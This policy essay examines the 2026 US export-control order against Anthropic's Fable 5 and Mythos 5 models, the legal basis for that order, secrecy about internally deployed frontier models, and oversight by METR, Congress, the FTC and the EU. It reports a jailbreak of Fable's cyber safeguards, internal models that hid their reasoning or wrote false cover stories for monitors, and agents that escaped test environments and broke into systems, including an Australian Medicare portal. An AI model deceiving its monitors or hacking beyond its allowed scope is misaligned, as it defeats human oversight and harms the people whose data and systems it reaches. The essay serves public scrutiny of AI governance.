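On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had also attacked the safeguards, but none found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic had warned that somebody probably would eventually find one.

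Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Amazon was one of Anthropic's main investors and not an obvious opponent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes the next day, Friday 12 June, mostly from officials' accounts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff met in the morning. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt that they had "proof". In three phone calls, they urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. He replied that the bypass was narrow and posed much less risk than a general jailbreak.

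Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a suit over the order.

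Early reports differed on whether Lutnick had given a reason for the restrictions. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, said he gave no basis for them, while Reuters reported that he had cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The letter seems to have named a danger without giving evidence of it. Anthropic learned about the suspected jailbreak only from conversations with officials.

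Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have worked, because a Brazilian student in Ohio connects from an American address. Checking passports might have worked eventually, but Anthropic couldn't have done it in an evening for a product it described as available to hundreds of millions of people. Since one mistake could be a crime, the company switched both models off for Americans as well.

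Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the supposed jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Sacks, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), gave a much more alarming account, claiming that the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model.

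They may have been describing the same demonstration. The owner of a program can use a list of its flaws to repair it, and an attacker can use the same list to break in. The important questions are how serious the flaws were and how much Fable added to the tools attackers already had, and the letter contained no technical findings on either.

### The approved partners

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for the organisations listed in the attached Annex A and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list includes more than 100 American institutions, among them large companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department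 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed in return to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which Lutnick didn't explain further. He also reserved the right to change the terms.

Fable stayed offline, although it was the weaker and more heavily guarded of the two models. This suggests that officials cared about who was using a model, not only what it could do, since they could check a hundred institutions but not the general public.

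On the same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked it to limit the launch, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The request came with no licence requirement or threat of penalties, but it was probably hard to refuse because OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products in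 one evening.

WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers as part of the approval process and got feedback on it. The company's executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House was making its choices.

Suppose two small firms test banks' software for security flaws, and only one of them is on the approved list. The approved firm can now search a client's code with the best model available, while the other has to use last year's. Some banks will move their business to the approved firm. The firm that loses them has no published standard to meet, no written reasons to dispute and nobody to appeal to, and it would be unwise to criticise the Commerce Department in public while officials are drawing up the next list. All of this can happen without any official acting in bad faith. Such a list picks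 winners and losers, although the administration denied being "in the business of picking winners and losers" in the White House fact sheet on its June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

According to Just Security, the law firm A&O Shearman noted that the June order had no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and urged companies to engage with the agencies "proactively" to improve their chances. This is sensible advice for large companies with a Washington office, but it is of little use to start-ups that don't have one.

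There is a good case for giving defenders a powerful hacking model first, which means somebody has to choose them. When Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing in the spring, it had no more duty to explain its choices than Lutnick had. Officials may also know more about foreign spying than Anthropic does. Semafor reported American concern that Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China, apparently referring to a South Korean telecoms company. But a company that falls out with Anthropic loses a supplier. Its executives have more reason to keep quiet in a dispute with the federal government, because they may also have contracts, permits and investigations to worry about.

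Foreign governments had even less say. European and other allied officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. A hospital in Milan, for example, could lose access to an AI model overnight because of a conversation between an American company and a US cabinet secretary, and the Italian government could do nothing to prevent it.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. He wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official said the administration had not given OpenAI any approval, because companies don't need it. The two statements, made within about a week of each other, contradict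 each other on whether the government approves models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that this volatility undercuts AI safety and governance in other countries too.

### Was using the models an export?

Export controls mostly work through public rules, which a company can check to see whether it needs a licence for its product, destination and customer. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, can also send an "is informed" letter, privately telling a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Secrecy is useful in those cases because a public proposal would give the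 buyer time to stock up.

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that an order based on this rule applied to foreigners of every nationality. The government could answer that a Chinese agent might use an account in Norway, which is possible, but the same argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost anything.

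The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It fits better because it isn't tied to military intelligence or a list of countries. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before.

Neither provision helps the government unless Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein separates three things that the order might have been meant to control.

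| What the government might control | Whom the control would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for help with a cyberattack, for example | The letter covered the models as a whole and identified no such answers |
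| All use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside export controls |

The government needed the broadest of these readings, which has the weakest support. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For instance, an American engineer in Texas who gives a foreign colleague the design of a controlled jet engine may have exported it. A Fable user, however, types questions and reads answers without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code. As the Harvard essay points out, BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

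Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS took the same view of cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the industry has relied on since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export controls, so its members evidently thought existing law didn't cover it.

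The best reply is probably distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this to Claude. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, giving access to it starts to look like exporting it slowly. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to object code, the translated version of a programmer's source code that a computer runs. A determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it's hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one. This is convincing as a reading of the rules but less so as policy, because developers do distil models and the rules were written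 before anyone did.

The government might have a stronger case if it argued more narrowly that some dangerous answers from the models are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building certain hacking tools might qualify, and users plainly receive those instructions. But Lutnick's letter didn't mention answers or identify the controlled items that the models would help someone build.

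Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* differs from the Harvard essay on which provision the order used and what was wrong with it. It appeared before the letter was public, and guessed that Lutnick had used the better-known power to send "is informed" letters about weapons of mass destruction. It treated that tool as familiar and objected to the breadth of the order, which it called unprecedented. The Harvard essay, written after Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, questions whether the department has any power over access to a model. Limiting the order to Chinese and Russian users would largely meet Just Security's objection but would not address Harvard's. Just Security's guess was wrong but reasonable. Because the letter was secret, specialists had to argue for four days about an order to switch off two of the world's most capable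 AI models without knowing which law it rested on.

Rozenshtein, also writing before publication, thought the government had an at least "facially plausible" legal framework. He didn't think it had one when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Harvard essay found no better framework. BIS might have put the models on its public control list, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025. The emergency sanctions law, IEEPA, covers some cloud services, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from it, and an AI model's answers may well count as those.

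### What a court could have reviewed

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Legion dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. No judge ruled on any of the questions above.

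A longer case would have been difficult anyway. People who sue a federal agency normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public before making most rules and lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or poorly reasoned. Section 4821(a) of title 50 (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024) exempts export-control functions from both provisions, with two exceptions. Judge Lin had been able to call the government's reasons for the supply-chain designation arbitrary, but a company would have no obvious way to challenge an export order on that ground.

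Despite the exemption, a company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution or that an official acted entirely outside the statute, though judges usually accept the second argument only when the violation is clear. Legion's claim fit the second argument quite well, because the statute doesn't apply if using a website isn't an export. But Anthropic and the government disagreed most about whether Amazon's jailbreak was dangerous and whether GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, and a judge would almost certainly have left those questions to the executive.

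### Who examined the decision

The quickest public response came on 14 June, when more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. *On Fable and Export Controls*, by AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts that governments have a right to regulate AI companies but calls for a more grounded and transparent process.

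Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026), contains twelve questions. The members asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary, so secrecy would not be a good reason to withhold them. They set a deadline of 26 June, but members writing on their own account can't compel him to reply.

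Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, faced questions at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that there had been no interagency review of the order and that the law didn't require one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but they don't have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, could therefore decide alone that Anthropic needed permission for every foreign customer, even though an application to serve one customer in Denmark would have involved all four departments.

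Kessler's answer also left out the emerging-technology provision the four members had asked about, and explained the practice for "is informed" letters instead. The members read that provision as requiring both an interagency process and public notice before the department controls a new technology. If they are right, the department can't avoid those steps by putting its decision in a letter.

Lutnick didn't act alone. The Treasury, the White House and the NSA all took part that Friday, and Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own assessment of the models, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, as the body that does such assessments. But a formal review, unlike a round of urgent calls, would have given a department that disagreed a chance to object on the record, where Congress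 could later find the objection.

The government has a serious case for acting quickly. Fable was on sale to the public, and if the jailbreak worked, each extra hour gave foreign intelligence services more time to collect ways of breaking into American systems. A public consultation would have taken months, and a detailed public explanation might have taught the technique to others. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before ordering it to. Mayer Brown doubts the legal theory but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of military-intelligence use some factual basis. Most voters expect a government to be able to stop a dangerous release, even on a Friday evening.

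Urgency justifies much less of what came afterwards. Lutnick could have given Anthropic the evidence in confidence on the Saturday, set an end date for the order and listed what the company had to fix, but he imposed the controls "until further notice". The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models, and Rozenshtein points out that they may have included some of the people best able to repair the safeguards. Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but officials never explained why that model could stay online if the flaws were as grave as Sacks believed.

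That last point led some people to suspect that the order was a continuation of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and Hegseth encouraged them by publicly celebrating the order. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are evidence against this, because they suggest the administration was worried about any model with strong hacking skills. Still, OpenAI was able to negotiate its launch, while Anthropic received a 90-minute ultimatum.

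In its statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued in an essay earlier that month that the government should be able to stop a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism. Such a process might still have led to a decision against the company. Anthropic warned that recalling models over every narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry, but a regulator could reasonably decide that a model as capable as Fable needs stronger safeguards than its rivals do.

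The R Street Institute called the directive the preclearance regime that the June order had disclaimed, applied with less process than the voluntary scheme it replaced. The Cato Institute, also usually wary of regulation, concluded that Congress should pass a framework for AI. Kessler instead described the episode as a step towards objective standards for the whole government, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*.

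At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, given that the June scheme is voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers who ignore the scheme now know that his bureau can restrict who gets their models.

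## Secrecy about frontier models in government and companies, 2025 to 2026

Kessler's warning matters most to a company that wants to sell its model, but companies also build models that only their own staff use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, calls this "internal deployment". Outsiders usually learn about such a model only when its developer chooses to tell them. The federal government has also kept secrets, including the rules for testing new models that it discussed with the companies.

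### Models that only their developers use

In April 2025, Apollo expected AI companies to increasingly keep their best models for internal use. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company with a model that can do their work may gain more by using it to develop the next model faster than by having it answer customers' questions. Some models might never go on sale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the company's position in July, covers an unreleased model known only as Model 2. Anthropic judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

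The version of a model that employees use can be more dangerous than the one on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which they train to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. When a chatbot on sale misbehaves, customers complain, and journalists and rival companies test it, but only a few employees could notice if an internal model hid a flaw in its successor's code.

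Regulators cannot ask about an AI system they do not know about, and without a legal power to ask, they may never find out about it. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must send their trial plans to the regulator before they begin testing, but American law has no equivalent for AI companies.

Apollo asked the companies to fill this gap themselves. Before staff start using a highly advanced model, the company would describe the model's abilities and safeguards in a document and share it with cleared employees and the relevant government agencies. In return, the government might offer help with energy supplies or security. Apollo also examined more than 20 passed and proposed laws and found that most of their definitions of "deploy" could cover internal use. A regulator could argue for that reading in court, but a company could reasonably reply that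 it had understood "deploy" to mean release.

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The models had reportedly been hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning, or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring it. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

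The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't easily check what they said. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also behind the hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

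Anthropic is right about that, so caution over releases has drawbacks as well as benefits for oversight. Most people would want a company to withhold a model it can't control. But customers, journalists and independent researchers then couldn't test the model, while the company could keep using it to build the next one. Legislators would be writing rules based on evidence from products well behind the frontier. And the company might gain the kind of exclusive capability that the Forethought researchers warned about.

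### What outsiders learned late, or never

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't find out until September, so for about three months ministers had no reason to ask what else the agent might have reached. In November, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

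Independent auditors see more than the public does, but they can't always share it. Three researchers at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They tended to agree, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

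The METR reviewers had read the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the METR review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

In September, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, much as government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR more access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

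Anthropic can still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what had been removed. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

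Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a faster way to do AI research could intensify the race. Publishing it would also give away Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction. The value of a lead depends on how much AI speeds up research, so the missing evidence is relevant to whether one company could pull far ahead of the others. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few noted exceptions.

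Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw their access whenever it likes. The comparison with banks fails on this last point, because a bank can't withdraw its supervisor's access. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that other researchers need the evidence behind an auditor's verdict so that they can challenge it. Nobody yet has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so the verdict is largely a matter of judgement. METR's October review partly addresses Gyges's objection, since it found a weakness that the public report had hidden, but it doesn't address Cotra's, because the public still had to take METR's word for what was in the examples.

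### Federal secrecy since June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI in defence and intelligence, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and to make sure that no company can disable or alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. One of the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic was that it could do this. Agencies must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly violate the policy. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require any report to Congress.

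The memorandum is public, but it called for a classified annex within 90 days, or by early September. It replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden, which also had a classified annex but came with a published list of prohibited AI uses.

EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum professes respect for constitutional rights without protecting them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and the order of 2 June on testing new models as part of a more careful approach. Both views have some merit, because the memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and requires agencies to test their AI systems, but makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying those rules and gives nobody a right to enforce them in court.

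The order of 2 June had asked officials to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. On 4 August they discussed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that they had no plan to publish the details. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Officials finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

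The day before, 28 organisations had asked Trump to publish it, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts for national security. But it argues that if only the largest companies have seen the framework, smaller developers are at a disadvantage and regulators may end up serving the companies they review. This is a strong argument because, although officials have good reason to hide the exact tests, a start-up can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know which models need one, how long it takes or who decides.

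On 29 September the White House announced an accord with AI companies, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop models and rent out much of the computing power that other developers use. The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, stop the models from hacking other systems, accept independent audits and have a board committee review reports on these controls. Nobody announced a way to enforce the promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

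The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, attended the event and offered "steady hands" but proposed no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He told reporters that rapid progress had made the House AI task force's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The name comes from Trump's attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief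 of staff.

The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks.

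The government had already told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It did so after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They had made no rules, so the warning's force came from the government's other powers over the companies, such as contracts and export controls.

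Michael is an awkward choice to run the reporting because he negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic and wrote the memorandum that called the company a supply-chain risk. An executive might well hesitate to tell him about an embarrassing failure without knowing where the information would end up. American aviation avoids this problem by having pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which can't take away their licences.

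In an interview with Curi (2026) for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Kupor defended the lack of new rules by saying that rigid ones could soon be out of date. Curi adds that Kupor and other officials think audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. They have a point about listed companies, but securities law exists to protect investors, so an incident that exposes Australian patients' data without affecting the share price might never have to appear in a filing.

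The government's own testers may also be losing some independence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House wanted quick releases, it could then learn of a bad test result before anyone else and press the testers to soften it. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but an informal channel would leave little trace.

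The June order and memorandum are public, and reporters have quoted from the accord. The annex is classified, and the testing framework was still secret on 6 October. That day, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators had written to officials to ask how much industry had influenced the framework. The intelligence and armed services committees could ask to see the annex and the framework in private. No public record seems to show whether they have, or which members of Congress officials have briefed, so voters can't tell whether anyone they elected has checked either document.

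### Reporting duties in published law

State and European laws already require AI companies to report some of what is voluntary under the accord. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires developers to register with the state. The governor's office said at the signing that the act would take effect in January 2027.

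| | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
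| European Union, AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | None announced | None announced | None |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of 3 percent of annual sales at that rate would be about $2 billion, which a board would have to take seriously.

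Both state laws explicitly cover internal use, an improvement on laws that apply only to products. But Kwon and Casper find large gaps in both. Neither law defines important terms such as "extensively" or specifies which model changes require an updated report between quarterly reports. The states receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to verify them.

SB 53 might not have covered the Medicare breach. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if this happens outside a test and points to a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a health portal and hurt nobody could fall outside all of these categories. Even if the law did apply, OpenAI would have had to tell California officials, who had no duty to tell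 the Australian government.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* notes that an order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and made some federal funding depend on states having no "onerous" AI laws. Companies can fairly complain about having to follow fifty different sets of rules, but a president can't repeal a state law by order. His lawyers have to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, which is harder while Congress has passed no AI safety law.

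State legislators continue to support frontier AI safety laws. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the sponsors of three such laws, calls recent hacking by AI agents "a warning shot to us all".

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers. The voluntary code that goes with the AI Act gives a company two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

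On 4 December, the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The cases may depend on an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market, which some lawyers think puts these incidents outside the Commission's authority.

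The Commission reasonably answers that the exemption lets developers experiment without filling in forms, and that an agent breaking into a stranger's computer is no longer part of an experiment. Kwon and Casper also read the act as covering a system that a company puts into service for its own use, unless its sole purpose is scientific research. It would be hard to describe a model that writes most of a company's production code as serving only research. Still, the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment, and the code requires detailed reports for models on the market but not for those used only internally.

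The act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever runs them. It therefore doesn't cover a European army's targeting system or an intelligence service's tool for sorting intercepted messages, even if a private company built them. Member states insisted on keeping control of national security, so oversight of these systems depends on each country's parliament and courts. A developer still has its duties under the act for the civilian version of the same model.

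### The FTC's demands

Unlike the task force, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

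The FTC is using its ordinary power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it didn't need a new law. For example, if OpenAI had told customers that its agents couldn't leave their test environments, and internal emails showed that managers knew otherwise, the agency could bring a case. But a company that says nothing about its internal models is much less likely to deceive anyone. A law against deception therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend silence, so it works better alongside a duty to report.

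The public may also wait a long time for results, because the FTC keeps the documents it collects confidential unless it brings a case or publishes a study. The inquiry is also close to the White House, since FTC chair Ferguson serves on a task force that reports to the president. When Trump named the bodies that would deal with misuse of AI, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

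### What secrecy protects

Some secrecy is justified. Model weights are the clearest case, and even auditors rarely need to take a copy away. A report that described how the agent entered the Medicare portal would have shown other attackers how to get in until someone closed the gap. Test questions also have to stay secret. A developer that knew them could train its model on the answers, and a high score would then show only that the model had memorized them. In a hacking test, a developer that wanted to avoid government review could train the model to score just below the threshold.

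None of this justifies hiding that an incident happened, when the company discovered it, or what standard its model had to meet. Those facts are of little use to a thief, and they help legislators and voters judge the people in charge.

### Safeguards that keep the secrets

Legislative staff with security clearances could read most of what the public can't. Members of Congress rarely have time to study a 200-page risk report, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A few cleared engineers working for the relevant committees could compare the testing framework with the test results and tell members what to ask. A clearance covers only government secrets, though, so to see an AI company's internal reports they would need the company's consent, a subpoena or a new law.

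They would also need a way to act on what they found. Senators who knew about the secret collection of telephone records couldn't tell voters about it. A 1976 Senate resolution lets the full Senate vote to disclose classified information over the president's objection, but the Senate has apparently never done so. A 60-day deadline for the executive to justify continued secrecy to a committee might work better, because staying silent would no longer be the executive's easiest option.

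Inspectors general already work inside the agencies and can examine classified work. They could check whether the Commerce Department's testers had changed a result under pressure, or whether an agency had granted too many exceptions under the June memorandum. In the intelligence agencies, an employee can report an urgent concern to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.

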